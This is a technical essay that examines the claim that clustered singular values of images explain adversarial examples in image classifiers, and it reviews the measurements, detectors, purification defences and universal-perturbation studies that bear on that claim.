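Random perturbations can also turn singular vectors sharply, which is a problem for the theory because networks tolerate random noise considerably larger than the perturbations that fool them. For example, if we change all four entries of diag(1.01, 1) by 0.01 with randomly chosen signs, the leading singular vector turns by about 17° or more in 10 of the 16 possible cases. Random noise can turn singular vectors less than the worst case permits, and *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* proves a better bound for changes unrelated to the matrix. This might explain some of the difference between random and adversarial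 perturbations, but proponents of the theory would have to show that the effect is large enough.

### What a fixed filter does with the change

A filter in a trained convolutional network is a fixed set of weights. At each position, it multiplies the image's values by these weights and adds the products. If W is the filter, A the image and E the perturbation, the response goes from W·A to W·A + W·E. The change, W·E, does not depend on A, so it cannot depend on how close A's singular values are.

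In the example, adding E raises the response of a filter whose four weights are all ½ from 1.005 to 1.015 for diag(1.01, 1), and from 1.5 to 1.51 for diag(2, 1). The response rises by 0.01 in both cases, although the singular vectors turn 55 times as far in the first. For any filter of length one, the response to either image can change by at most 0.014, the length of E. Adding E changes the response of any fixed linear filter by the same amount for every image, which is an inference from the mathematics, not an experimental result.

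The large turn has so little effect because the pieces of the decomposition cancel. Before the change, diag(1.01, 1) was the sum of two pieces with a single non-zero entry each, 1.01 and 1. Afterwards, the decomposition is

```
1.01  0.01       0.735  0.454        0.275  -0.444
0.01  1.00   =   0.454  0.281   +   -0.444   0.719
```

The off-diagonal entries of the first piece have changed from 0 to 0.454 and those of the second from 0 to −0.444, so their sum has changed by only 0.01. A filter receives the sum of the two pieces, which is the image.

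Later layers can still amplify the difference, by an amount that depends on the network's weights and on which units are active at that image. Both determine the Jacobian there. In their proof about random convolutional networks, Daniely and Mehalel bound the singular values of the convolution operator, the matrix by which a layer multiplies its input. This bound does not depend on the image's singular values.

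Defences are also evidence against premise 3, because they make networks far more robust without changing the singular values of the test images. The image-SVD theory can explain this only if robust networks are less affected by the instability, so the explanation must include the network as well as the images.

### Where the instability would matter

The turning of singular vectors would matter only if a network treated the pieces of the decomposition separately. A network that began by keeping only the strongest piece of its input, for example, would behave as Ong and colleagues describe. With diag(1.01, 1), the perturbation would change what the network kept by 0.75, or 53 times the length of the perturbation. With diag(2, 1), the change would be 0.028, only twice the length.

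Some networks do use individual eigenvectors. Some graph networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks, take eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph as part of their input. *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs* (2023) proves that when two eigenvalues are close, a small change to the graph can greatly alter these eigenvectors. Other networks compute an eigendecomposition in one of their layers. Wang, Dang and colleagues explain in *Robust Differentiable SVD* (2021) that close eigenvalues make the derivatives of the eigenvectors numerically unstable, which often prevents these networks from training well, especially when the matrices are large.

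Even in such networks, two close singular values are harmless if the network uses only the space that their vectors span. *Equivariant and Stable Positional Encoding for More Powerful Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proposes layers that give the same result for any choice of axes within a group of eigenvectors. Their stability then depends on the gap between the last eigenvalue in the group and the first outside it. Similarly, the stability of a subspace approximation depends on the gap between the last value it retains and the first it drops, and gaps among the retained values are irrelevant.

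Inception v3, which Ong and colleagues attacked, has no layer that decomposes its input. Training might have led it to compute something similar, but we can't determine that from the singular values of images. We would have to measure the network's own responses.

*Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tried to separate the effects of singular values and singular vectors by replacing the singular values of attacked images with those of the clean originals. Accuracy rose slightly under PGD and more under AutoAttack. The paper concludes that PGD's adversarial information is spread equally over the values and the vectors. If rotation of the singular vectors were the whole explanation, restoring the values should not have helped. However, the replacement also adds a noise pattern to the image, so the test does not isolate the effect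 of the values.

### Do approximation, pooling and rectification supply the missing step?

Ong and colleagues argue that the subspace approximation becomes more stable if the network loses less to approximation, pooling, dropout and rectification. These terms come from Kuo's earlier work. In *On Data-Driven Saak Transform*, Kuo and Chen (2017) treat a layer as a set of filters that span a subspace, and ask how well the input can be reconstructed from the layer's output. The approximation loss is ‖f − f̂‖², where f is the input and f̂ is its best approximation within the subspace. ReLU sets negative responses to zero, so only the filters with positive responses contribute to the reconstruction f′. The rectification loss is ‖f̂ − f′‖².

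These quantities measure missing information, and a layer that discards information does not necessarily amplify a perturbation. LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, begins with six filters, each covering a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. A patch has 25 dimensions and the filters span at most six of them, so perturbations in at least 19 dimensions do not affect the six responses. Projecting a perturbation orthogonally onto a fixed subspace never makes it longer.

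The other losses do not amplify perturbations either. ReLU changes its output by at most as much as its input changes. Maximum pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring responses, changes its output by at most the largest change among them. Dropout switches off random units during training and is normally inactive afterwards. If the filters are not perpendicular, the reconstruction f′ can jump when a response crosses zero, because it then loses a whole direction. But the network passes on the response, which changes continuously, rather than the reconstruction.

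A lossless layer would not make a network robust. Kuo and Chen's Saak transform pairs every filter with its negative, so ReLU always preserves the response of one of the two, and the transform can keep enough filters to reconstruct the input exactly. A network could apply this transform, reverse it, and pass the recovered image to any fragile classifier. Its first stage would be lossless, but it would fail on the same adversarial examples as the classifier alone.

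Two months before the image-SVD theory appeared, Kuo helped run a relevant experiment. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built networks without training them by gradient descent. They chose the convolutional filters by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which image patches vary most. They also added a constant to the responses that was large enough to keep them all positive, so that ReLU changes nothing. The table gives these networks' accuracy under attacks aimed at them.

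| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 62% |
| FGSM | 4% | 6% |
| BIM | 1% | 12% |
| DeepFool | 2% | 16% |

Removing the rectification loss did not make the networks robust. But the test is incomplete, because the constant is not needed in the last convolutional layer, the fully connected layers still use ReLU, and the losses from approximation and pooling remain.

In a more telling experiment, Kuo and colleagues built three networks with the same convolutional layers and different fully connected layers. DeepFool images made for the first network cut its MNIST accuracy to 2%, but the other two still classified 79% and 81% of them correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 16% for the target and 47% and 48% for the others. The fully connected layers of all three networks received identical convolutional responses to each image, so if an unstable approximation in the convolutional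 layers were the main cause, the images should have reduced accuracy about equally in all three. The accuracy of the other two did fall, so the shared layers may explain some of the effect. DeepFool also stops just past the target network's decision boundary, which limits transfer. Kuo and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to the way convolutional networks connect their layers from end to end, and thought the method of choosing the weights had little to do with it.

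If two eigenvalues of the patch covariance are close, a slightly different set of training images could give such a network quite different PCA filters. Premise 1 applies here, but the covariance matrix summarises many patches, and the filters are fixed before an attacker alters a test image.

### Colour images and tensor-train SVD

SVD applies to matrices, while a colour image is a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Ong and colleagues extended their theory to colour images with tensor-train SVD (TT-SVD), a method that *A Randomized Block Krylov Method for Tensor Train Approximation* (2023) credits to Oseledets. It replaces the array with a chain of smaller arrays, called cores, one for each dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its dimensions in the order height, width and colour, it works as follows:

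1. Lay the image out as a matrix with 32 rows, one for each row of pixels, and 32 × 3 = 96 columns. Apply SVD and keep the r₁ largest singular values. The left singular vectors form the first core.
2. Multiply the right singular vectors by their singular values, and rearrange the result into a matrix with 32r₁ rows and 3 columns. Apply SVD again and keep r₂ singular values, at most 3. The left singular vectors form the second core.
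3. The remaining r₂ × 3 numbers form the third core.

The value at a given row, column and colour is the product of a list of r₁ numbers from the first core, an r₁ × r₂ matrix from the second and a list of r₂ numbers from the third. With r₁ = 10 and r₂ = 2, the cores hold 966 numbers instead of 3,072. The reconstruction is exact if nothing is cut off. Otherwise, the error for a three-dimensional array is at most √2 times that of the best tensor train with the same r₁ and r₂, according to *Compressed Sensing with Quantized Tensor Trains (QTTs)* (2026).

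The extension changes the argument little. With the dimensions in this order, only the first SVD can produce more than three singular values, and it decomposes an ordinary matrix with the image's colour channels placed side by side. The network also still receives the image, not its cores.

### Merging close singular values

Ong and colleagues also used the theory to build a detector, which they call robust TT-SVD. It merges close singular values into bins, reconstructs the image, and measures the L2 distance between the image and its reconstruction. If the distance is too large, the detector treats the image as adversarial.

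The 2 × 2 example shows why merging could work. Suppose that merging replaces the singular values in a bin with their average and keeps the vectors. It then turns diag(1.01, 1) into diag(1.005, 1.005), which is 0.007 from the original. The perturbed matrix has singular values of 1.016 and 0.994, which also average 1.005, and merging turns it into exactly the same matrix. This removes the perturbation, and the distance between the input and its reconstruction is now 0.016, more than twice as large as before. But merging also erases the original difference between 1.01 and 1, and it would treat a random perturbation the same way. The calculation involves no network, so a successful detector would not be evidence for premise 3.

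Merging the vectors too would be riskier. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) describes two ambiguities that affect any method using eigenvectors, and both also apply to singular vectors. Reversing a vector's sign gives an equally valid vector, and when several values are equal, any set of perpendicular axes for their shared space can be used. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), but if the software returns (0, −1) instead of (0, 1), the average is (½, −½), which is perpendicular to the first average. The result of averaging the vectors in a bin therefore depends on arbitrary choices unless the algorithm first fixes the signs and axes.

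Ong and colleagues tested the detector on 337 images from a set of 1,000 released by the organisers of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. It caught between 93.2% and 99.7% of the adversarial versions, depending on the attack. However, the detector flags any image whose distance is above 1,000, and they had selected the 337 images because their distance was below 1,000 before any attack. The selected images therefore could not cause false alarms, but the detector would have flagged nearly all of the other 663 without any perturbation. Ong and colleagues recommend smoothing or cropping complex images first, and they claim success only against strong, static attacks, in which the attacker does not adapt to the detector.

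## Image spectra before and after an attack

Unlike most explanations of adversarial examples, the image-SVD theory makes predictions that can be checked by measuring images alone. If closely spaced singular values make images vulnerable, data sets with more widely spaced singular values should be harder to attack. Ong and colleagues also predicted that attacks push the singular values closer together and that effective defences spread them out. They reported measurements supporting all three.

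### One slope per image

Ong and colleagues summarised each image by its TT-SVD slope. They fitted this slope to the image's 5th to 25th largest singular values, assuming that singular values decay exponentially and so their logarithms fall along a straight line. A slope closer to zero means the values are closer together. For colour images, they placed the colour dimension between height and width so that both SVD steps of the tensor train would give a long list of singular values, then averaged the two slopes.

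The average slope for ImageNet was −0.072. With natural logarithms, this means each singular value is about 7% smaller than the one before. A power law, in which the kth value is proportional to 1/k, would give a slope of about −0.074 over the same range, so we can't tell from the slope which kind of decay photographs have.

The slope is also only a proxy for the quantity in the theorem, the gap between singular values relative to the size of the perturbation. Halving an image's contrast halves every gap but leaves the slope unchanged. Ong and colleagues partly corrected for this by measuring perturbations relative to the length of the image, but much of that length comes from the first four singular values, which are not used to calculate the slope.

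### Four data sets in the predicted order

They measured the spectral slopes of 1,000 images from each of four data sets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then attacked the networks with perturbations of increasing size.

| Data set | Image size | Accuracy on clean images | Average slope and spread between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 99.3% | −0.40 ± 0.5 |
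| SVHN | 32 × 32, colour | 95.1% | −0.38 ± 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 85.8% | −0.17 ± 0.04 |
| ImageNet | 299 × 299, colour | 74.8% | −0.072 ± 0.019 |

MNIST was the most robust, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is the order of the slopes, as the theory predicts, but it is also the order of accuracy on clean images. Unlike the other three, ImageNet has a thousand classes instead of ten and uses the Inception v3 network. With only four data sets, we can't separate the effect of the slope from the effects of these differences.

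The sizes of the differences in slope and robustness don't match well either. CIFAR-10 has less than half the slope of SVHN but was only slightly less robust. MNIST and SVHN have almost the same slope, yet MNIST was clearly more robust.

Image size affects the slope too. A 32 × 32 image has only 32 singular values in each SVD step, so the 25th is near the end, whereas in a 299 × 299 image it is among the largest tenth. As a rough estimate from random-matrix theory, an image of pure colour noise should have a slope of about −0.03 at 32 × 32 pixels and −0.004 at 299 × 299, although neither image has any structure. Part of the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may therefore come from the number of pixels.

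The MNIST figure is also problematic because the digits fill at most 20 of the 28 rows. The singular values from the 21st onwards are therefore zero and have no logarithm to fit a line to. This may be why the spread for MNIST is larger than the slope.

A comparison within one data set would avoid most of these problems. ImageNet slopes vary from image to image by about a quarter of their average, so the theory predicts that images with the flattest slopes are the easiest to fool. Ong and colleagues compared only the averages of whole data sets.

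### Attacks flatten the slope, and so does noise

They next measured the slopes of 1,000 ImageNet images after each of nine attacks.

| Change to the images | Accuracy | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.072 |
| BIM, L-infinity | 1.6% | −0.069 |
| BIM, L2 | 1.4% | −0.068 |
| Universal perturbation, L-infinity | 19.6% | −0.068 |
| Universal perturbation, L2 | 19.6% | −0.068 |
| Single gradient step, L-infinity | 25% | −0.068 |
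| Single gradient step, L2 | 25% | −0.067 |
| CW | 17% | −0.067 |
| DeepFool | 13.4% | −0.066 |
| Patch | 0% | −0.062 |
| 30% random noise | Not reported | −0.061 |

All nine attacks flattened the average slope. With 1,000 images, the uncertainty in each average is about 0.0006, so the effect is probably real. But the attacks moved the average by 0.003 to 0.010, which is small compared with the spread of 0.019 between clean images. A slope of −0.067 could belong to an attacked image or to a clean one that is slightly flatter than average.

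The attacks that flattened the slope most were not the most effective either. Excluding the patch, which is much larger than the other perturbations, BIM was by far the most effective attack but changed the slope about as little as any. DeepFool changed the slope most but left nearly ten times as many images correctly classified as BIM did. Some of DeepFool's effect on the slope may come from enlarging its perturbations after they had already succeeded, since the original ones would presumably have flattened it less.

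The noise result is the biggest problem for the theory, because random noise flattened the slope more than any attack did. A flatter slope is therefore not a sign of an attack. However, if the 30% refers to length relative to the image, the noise was almost four times as large as most of the attacks. The effect of random noise on a singular value grows roughly with the square of the noise's size, so noise as small as the attacks should flatten the slope by less than 0.001. The attacks other than the patch flattened it by 0.003 to 0.006. Attacks therefore do seem to disturb this part of the spectrum more than random noise of equal size, but this doesn't show that the flattening causes the misclassification.

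### Attacks that need no roughness

Ong and colleagues interpret a flatter slope as a rougher image, and say that adversarial examples tend to increase roughness. Spatial deformation (stAdv) is a counterexample because it is smooth, but they reply that it needs a much larger change to succeed, as their theory would predict. They also had to relax the setting that keeps the deformation smooth, from 10⁻² on MNIST to 10⁻³ on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁶ on ImageNet, and concluded that smooth attacks are much harder to make for complex images.

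The second part of this answer is better than the first. They measured the size of the change by its L2 length, which exaggerates deformations near sharp edges. The comparison was also uneven, because their deformation attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, whereas the other attacks, apart from the patch, could succeed with any wrong class. They also reported no slope for the deformed images, although these were the most likely to contradict the theory.

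Blurring may be a harder case for the theory. *NAPPure* describes adversarial attacks that use blur, occlusion and distortion, and finds that defences designed to remove added perturbations are much less effective against them. Gaussian blur made the slope steeper in Ong and colleagues' own measurements. If an attacker's blur does the same, attacks can succeed while moving the spectrum in the direction that the theory associates with robustness.

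### Do attacks change only a few singular values?

Later studies compared individual singular values instead of fitting a slope. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) compared the singular values of 5,000 images before and after PGD, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest relative changes were mostly in the lower part of the spectrum. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar test with PGD and CW on 1,000 images, using two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs.

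The measurements don't establish both teams' conclusion that adversarial perturbations are approximately low-rank, meaning that a few singular vectors account for most of the perturbation. A perturbation can rotate the singular vectors without changing the singular values. For example, rotating the 2 × 2 matrix diag(1, 1) by 0.01 radians leaves both singular values at 1, but the difference between the old and new matrices has full rank, with both singular values about 0.01. The relative changes are, unsurprisingly, largest for the smallest singular values, where the same absolute change is a larger fraction of the original value.

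Liu and colleagues also prove that each gradient step lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes. But this subspace comes from the network's Jacobian, and even a perturbation along a single direction in input space can have full rank when its values are arranged as an image matrix.

*SRAP* (2026), a method for protecting photographs from face-swapping software, decomposes the perturbation itself. It compares the singular values of a PGD perturbation with those of the same perturbation after its pixels have been shuffled. Shuffling keeps every value but destroys the pattern, so the shuffled version shows what the spectrum would look like without a pattern. *SRAP* also compares attacks that started from different random points. Their leading singular subspaces agreed most, relative to a baseline, at about 45 dimensions, which suggests that the pattern does not depend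 only on the starting point.

The best evidence that low-rank perturbations are sufficient for an attack comes from constructing them. Savostianova and colleagues modified PGD so that the perturbation in each colour channel could use only a limited number of singular vectors but kept the same L2 length. The table gives the accuracy of undefended networks.

| Maximum rank of the perturbation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
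|---|---|---|
| 10% of full rank | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 1.8% | 0.3% |

For CIFAR-10, 10% of full rank is about three singular vectors per channel, so an attack can do nearly all its damage without spreading roughness over the whole spectrum. The general roughness of many adversarial images is therefore not essential to fooling the network. This doesn't refute the image-SVD theory, because a low-rank change can still rotate singular vectors.

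### Which singular values a network relies on

These tests all vary the images, but Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, compared how different networks respond to the same images. They rebuilt 1,000 ImageNet photographs from only their k largest singular values, for every possible k, and gave the rebuilt images to an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one.

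The ordinary network's accuracy rose sharply between ranks 50 and 100 and then levelled off, although people can hardly see what the components in that range add. On CIFAR-10, it levelled off at about rank 15. The robust network was less accurate on the complete images but reached its full accuracy at a much lower rank. At some low ranks, it was more than 20 percentage points ahead of the ordinary network on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

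The weak components contain useful information. Jere and colleagues removed the three largest singular values from CIFAR-10 images, which left pictures that are hard for a person to interpret, and trained a network on them. The network classified 28% of complete test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

This suggests a possible repair to the image-SVD theory. In photographs, the weak components have closely spaced singular values, which makes them unstable, so perhaps ordinary networks are fragile because they rely on these components and robust networks ignore them. The cause would then lie partly in the network's training, which the original theory leaves out. A simpler explanation is that weak components contribute little to the pixel values, so a small perturbation can cancel them however widely their singular values are spaced. Removing the weak components can't show whether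 weakness or close spacing matters, because the same components have both properties. These components also carry much of the fine detail, so the results also fit the view that ordinary networks depend too much on high frequencies.

Jere and colleagues also trained networks only on low-rank images and then attacked them with 20 steps of targeted PGD at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Training images | Accuracy on complete images | Attack success |
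|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full rank | 95.21% | 99.93% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 20 | 95.41% | 99.70% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 5 | 91.54% | 99.27% |
| ImageNet, full rank | 78.35% | 95.87% |
| ImageNet, rank 100 | 73.99% | 81.81% |
| ImageNet, rank 30 | 69.07% | 73.19% |

On ImageNet the attack succeeded less often, but accuracy fell somewhat. On CIFAR-10 there was almost no benefit, even for a network trained on just five components per colour channel. If reliance on weak components were the main cause of vulnerability, this network should have been much harder to fool. One possible reply is that the attacker could still add weak components at test time, and the network had not been trained to ignore them.

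### Putting the clean singular values back

*Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness* put clean singular values back into attacked images, which also restored the original slopes of their spectra, apart from small effects of rounding and clipping. This experiment therefore comes closest to testing whether the flattening matters. If the flattening caused the errors, they should mostly disappear.

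Restoring the slope was not enough to undo most PGD attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, whichever of four kinds of adversarial training the networks had received. The rotated singular vectors might still cause the errors, which would be consistent with the theory's first premise.

Accuracy rose much more under CW and AutoAttack, and the paper concludes that most of the adversarial information from these attacks is in the singular values. However, CW and one of the attacks in AutoAttack minimise the perturbation, so many of their images end up only just across the decision boundary. Almost any further change might push such an image back, which could also explain the rise in accuracy. Ruling this out would require checking whether a random change of the same size restores as much accuracy. Testing the opposite swap, with clean vectors and attacked values, would also help. All the networks were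 adversarially trained, so the results may not apply to ordinary ones.

### Detectors based on singular values

Altered singular values might reveal an attack even if they don't cause misclassification. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* records the normal range of a measure based on the small singular values of clean training images, and flags any image outside that range. Its reasoning is nearly the reverse of Ong and colleagues'. The leading singular values of an image are large and well separated, so a small perturbation barely changes them or their vectors, and the paper gives this as the reason people don't notice it. The small singular values change by a large fraction, which makes them useful for detection.

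The detector caught every adversarial MNIST image in the main tests, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90% at a perturbation size of 0.01 but only 78% to 81% at 0.3, depending on the attack. It could not detect extremely small perturbations, which leave even the small singular values nearly unchanged.

Ong and colleagues' detector had higher detection rates, but only on images that its threshold had preselected. It also caught the larger perturbations most easily. Its rate was lowest for DeepFool, whose perturbations were the smallest, with an average length of 3.7% of the image's. Its rates were highest for three of the L-infinity attacks, whose perturbations had lengths of 5.2% to 7.1%. We would expect this pattern from a detector that responds to the size of a perturbation, whatever its effect on the classifier. Neither detector was tested against an attacker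 trying to evade it.

### Why smoothing and compression help

Ong and colleagues' last prediction was that defences work by making the slope steeper. They measured the slope after applying each of six defences that smooth or rebuild an image. It steepened from −0.072 to between −0.079 (image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches) and −0.089 (cropping and rescaling). A Gaussian filter gave −0.088. Earlier studies had found that smoothing protects better than other input transformations, and Ong and colleagues proposed the steeper slope as the reason.

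Their own measurements include a counterexample. JPEG compression left the slope between −0.071 and −0.073 at the quality levels they reported, and reducing the colours to 4 bits left it at −0.071. Yet JPEG can be quite an effective defence against an attacker who doesn't expect it. In *TENSORSHIELD*, Entezari and Papalexakis attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then cleaned the images before classifying them. They compared low-rank tensor trains with SLQ, which compresses different blocks of an image at randomly chosen JPEG qualities.

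| Cleaning method | PGD | FGSM | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.10% | 18.40% | 7.49% |
| SLQ (JPEG) | 44.60% | 29.40% | 38.60% |
| Tensor train, one image at a time | 49.75% | 42.32% | 48.52% |
| Tensor train, five images together | 51.53% | 43.59% | 50.46% |

The tensor train did better, but SLQ still quadrupled accuracy under PGD. A steeper slope therefore can't be necessary for a defence to work.

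More generally, a successful defence is weak evidence about why a network was vulnerable. An attacker tunes the perturbation to a particular network, pixel by pixel. Any processing that the attacker didn't allow for can spoil this tuning, whether the network was vulnerable because of linearity, curvature, high dimension or something else. A filter's success against a fixed set of adversarial images is therefore consistent with all of the theories. Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, are a better test. If smoothing removed the cause of the vulnerability, an attacker who knew about the smoothing should still find it hard to fool the network.

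Simple filters usually fail this test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA, a standard adaptive attack, works well against averaging filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG. BPDA runs the real filter on the image but computes the gradient as if the filter changed nothing. This is nearly true of mild filters, so the gradient is still useful to the attacker. The Gaussian filter, which gives one of the steepest slopes in Ong and colleagues' measurements, therefore remains easy to attack.

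More elaborate methods, called purifiers, try to recover the clean image. Many rely on randomness, which makes their gradients noisy and attacks harder. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) write that the accuracy of such methods drops sharply under strong adaptive attacks, and that some may lose most of it when the attacker also knows the random numbers. The accuracy originally reported for these methods partly reflected how hard the gradient was to find.

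### Tensor-network purification

The most developed defence of this kind is tensor-network purification. In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) observed that an ordinary tensor decomposition is fitted to reproduce its input, including the perturbation. Their method first shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, which makes the perturbation more like ordinary noise. It then fits a tensor train to the small image and enlarges the result in steps. At each step it balances closeness to the input against closeness to the coarser version, so that the perturbation is less likely to return.

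They compared this method with existing decompositions on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using AutoAttack and a classifier with no other defence. The error column shows how much each method distorts clean images.

| Method | Error on clean images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.73% | 0.00% |
| Tensor ring | 0.017 | 94.34% | 0.98% |
| Tensor train | 0.051 | 87.30% | 36.13% |
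| Quantized tensor train | 0.061 | 84.57% | 51.56% |
| Tensor-network purification | 0.064 | 82.23% | 55.27% |

The tensor ring, a close relative of the tensor train, reproduced the images almost perfectly and gave almost no protection. Methods that discarded more detail protected better, so protection seems to come from discarding part of the input rather than from decomposing the image. SVD isn't essential either. Lin and colleagues got 38.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with deep image prior, which rebuilds each image with an untrained neural network. That was slightly more than the plain tensor train kept.

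Combined with an adversarially trained classifier, tensor-network purification reached 72.85%, compared with 67.73% for that classifier alone. Lin and colleagues also ran a version of PGD designed for randomised defences, which takes 200 steps and averages the gradient over 20 runs at each step. Their method beat all the defences they compared it with, judged by the worse of its results under this attack and AutoAttack. But they don't say whether the attacks computed gradients through the purifier or only through the classifier behind it. They argue that the method is hard to attack because it has no fixed parameters and adapts to each input. An attacker can still run the same algorithm, though at about 12 seconds per CIFAR-10 image a long attack would be slow. Without a test that clearly computes gradients through the purifier, we can't tell how much of the 55% comes from removing perturbations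 and how much from making the attack harder to carry out.

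## Directions shared by many inputs

Researchers can build a matrix with one direction per image and decompose that matrix instead of each image. The direction can be the gradient at the image, the perturbation that an attack found for it, or the boundary normal, which is perpendicular to the nearest part of the decision boundary. If many images are vulnerable along the same few directions, a few large singular values account for most of the matrix. Shared directions could explain why a single perturbation makes a network misclassify most images.

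### What the stack measures

Suppose three images have only two pixels each, and their gradients, scaled to length one, are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The matrix with these gradients as its rows has singular values √2.28 ≈ 1.51 and √0.72 ≈ 0.85, with right singular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. Every row has length one, so the squared singular values add up to 3, the number of images. On average, then, 2.28/3 = 76% of a gradient's squared length lies along (1, 0).

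Reversing the sign of any row leaves the singular values and right singular vectors unchanged, so they don't show whether a step raises or lowers the loss at a given image. For example, a step along (1, 0) raises the loss at all three images, but if the second gradient were (−0.8, −0.6), the same step would lower the loss at the second image.

Random vectors provide a baseline. A thousand random unit vectors with 150,528 entries are almost perpendicular, and their singular values all lie between about 0.92 and 1.08. Even so, the 100 leading singular vectors capture more than a tenth of the sample's total squared length, because SVD fits them to that sample. They would capture only about 0.07% of a new random vector's squared length. Any test of a shared subspace therefore needs images that were not used in the SVD.

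### The boundary normals of an ImageNet network

In their 2016 work on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected normals to the decision boundary of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, and stacked them into a matrix. They obtained each normal from the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification of an input, since the shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle. For a linear classifier with two classes, this matrix would have rank one, because the boundary is flat and all its normals lie along one line. The singular values of CaffeNet's matrix fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. The researchers concluded that most of the normals lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input.

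They then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to new images. The vector's L2 length was 2,000, about 4% of a typical image's.

| Perturbation of length 2,000 | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the whole input space | 10% |
| Random direction in the 100-dimensional subspace | Nearly 38% |
| Universal perturbation from their algorithm | 85% |

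The subspace clearly contains more harmful directions than the rest of the input space. But a random direction within it typically has only a tenth of its length along any particular direction in the subspace, and that component often has the wrong sign. The algorithm instead searches for a combination that works on many images. Its result can also extend outside these 100 directions, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from a better choice within the subspace and how much comes from components outside it.

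A universal perturbation is also much longer than necessary for any one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image, and that this is roughly √n times the length of the smallest perturbation that does so, where n is the number of input values. The smallest perturbation is therefore about 50 long. The universal perturbation has a length of 2,000, so it is a tenth as long as the noise but about 40 times as long as the smallest perturbation.

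Some of the shared directions also work on other networks. With an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, a universal perturbation made for VGG-19 fooled five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images, and one made for ResNet-152 fooled the others on 45.5% to 50.5%. A single network also has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five for GoogLeNet by processing the training images in different orders. These were nearly perpendicular, with inner products of at most 0.1 after scaling to length one. Two random directions in a 100-dimensional subspace would typically have an inner product of about 0.1, so the five perturbations seem to come from a space of at least 100 dimensions.

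### How much of each gradient lies in the subspace

A subspace can contain most of the gradients' squared length on average and still miss some gradients. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert gave a limit on how many it can miss. They call a subspace (α, δ)-viable if the unit-length gradient's projection onto it has length at least α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images.

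Square the singular values of the stacked gradients and divide by the number of images. The results are eigenvalues that add up to 1. Write s for the sum of the k largest. The theorem then states that, for any α below √s, the k leading directions span a subspace that is viable with

δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

Suppose the 100 largest eigenvalues hold 80% of the total, and take α = 0.5. The average squared projection is then 0.8. Let p be the share of gradients with a projection of at least 0.5. Their squared projections can't exceed 1, and the others are below 0.25, so

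0.8 ≤ p + 0.25(1 − p).

This gives p ≥ 0.73, so at least 73% of the gradients have a projection of 0.5 or more. A typical projection onto a random 100-dimensional subspace of a 150,528-dimensional input space is √(100/150,528) ≈ 0.026.

In this calculation, s is a share of the total only if the average gradient has not been subtracted. Dohmatob and colleagues call the matrix a covariance matrix, and they subtracted the average in their experiments. Doing so can remove the shared direction we are looking for. For example, a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros, even though one direction works for every image.

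A long projection does not guarantee a misclassification. If the network were linear, an attacker restricted to a subspace would need a perturbation twice as long as an unrestricted attacker's when the projection is 0.5, and 39 times as long when it is 0.026. Another theorem covers curved boundaries, using the margin, which is the network's score divided by the length of its gradient before scaling. If the gradient changes slowly enough and is not too weak, an attacker with perturbation budget ε can fool the network on all but a share δ of the images whose margin is at most αε/2. With α = 0.5, the margin must be at most a quarter of the budget. If 90% of images meet this condition, the attacker can fool the network on at least 63%.

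The attacker may choose a different vector in the subspace for each image, so the theorem does not guarantee a universal perturbation when k is greater than 1. It also covers only classifiers with two classes. Dohmatob and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on a LeNet trained to tell MNIST 0s from 8s, a much easier case than the thousand classes of ImageNet. In these tests, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the fooling rate along its eigenvector rose quickly with the budget.

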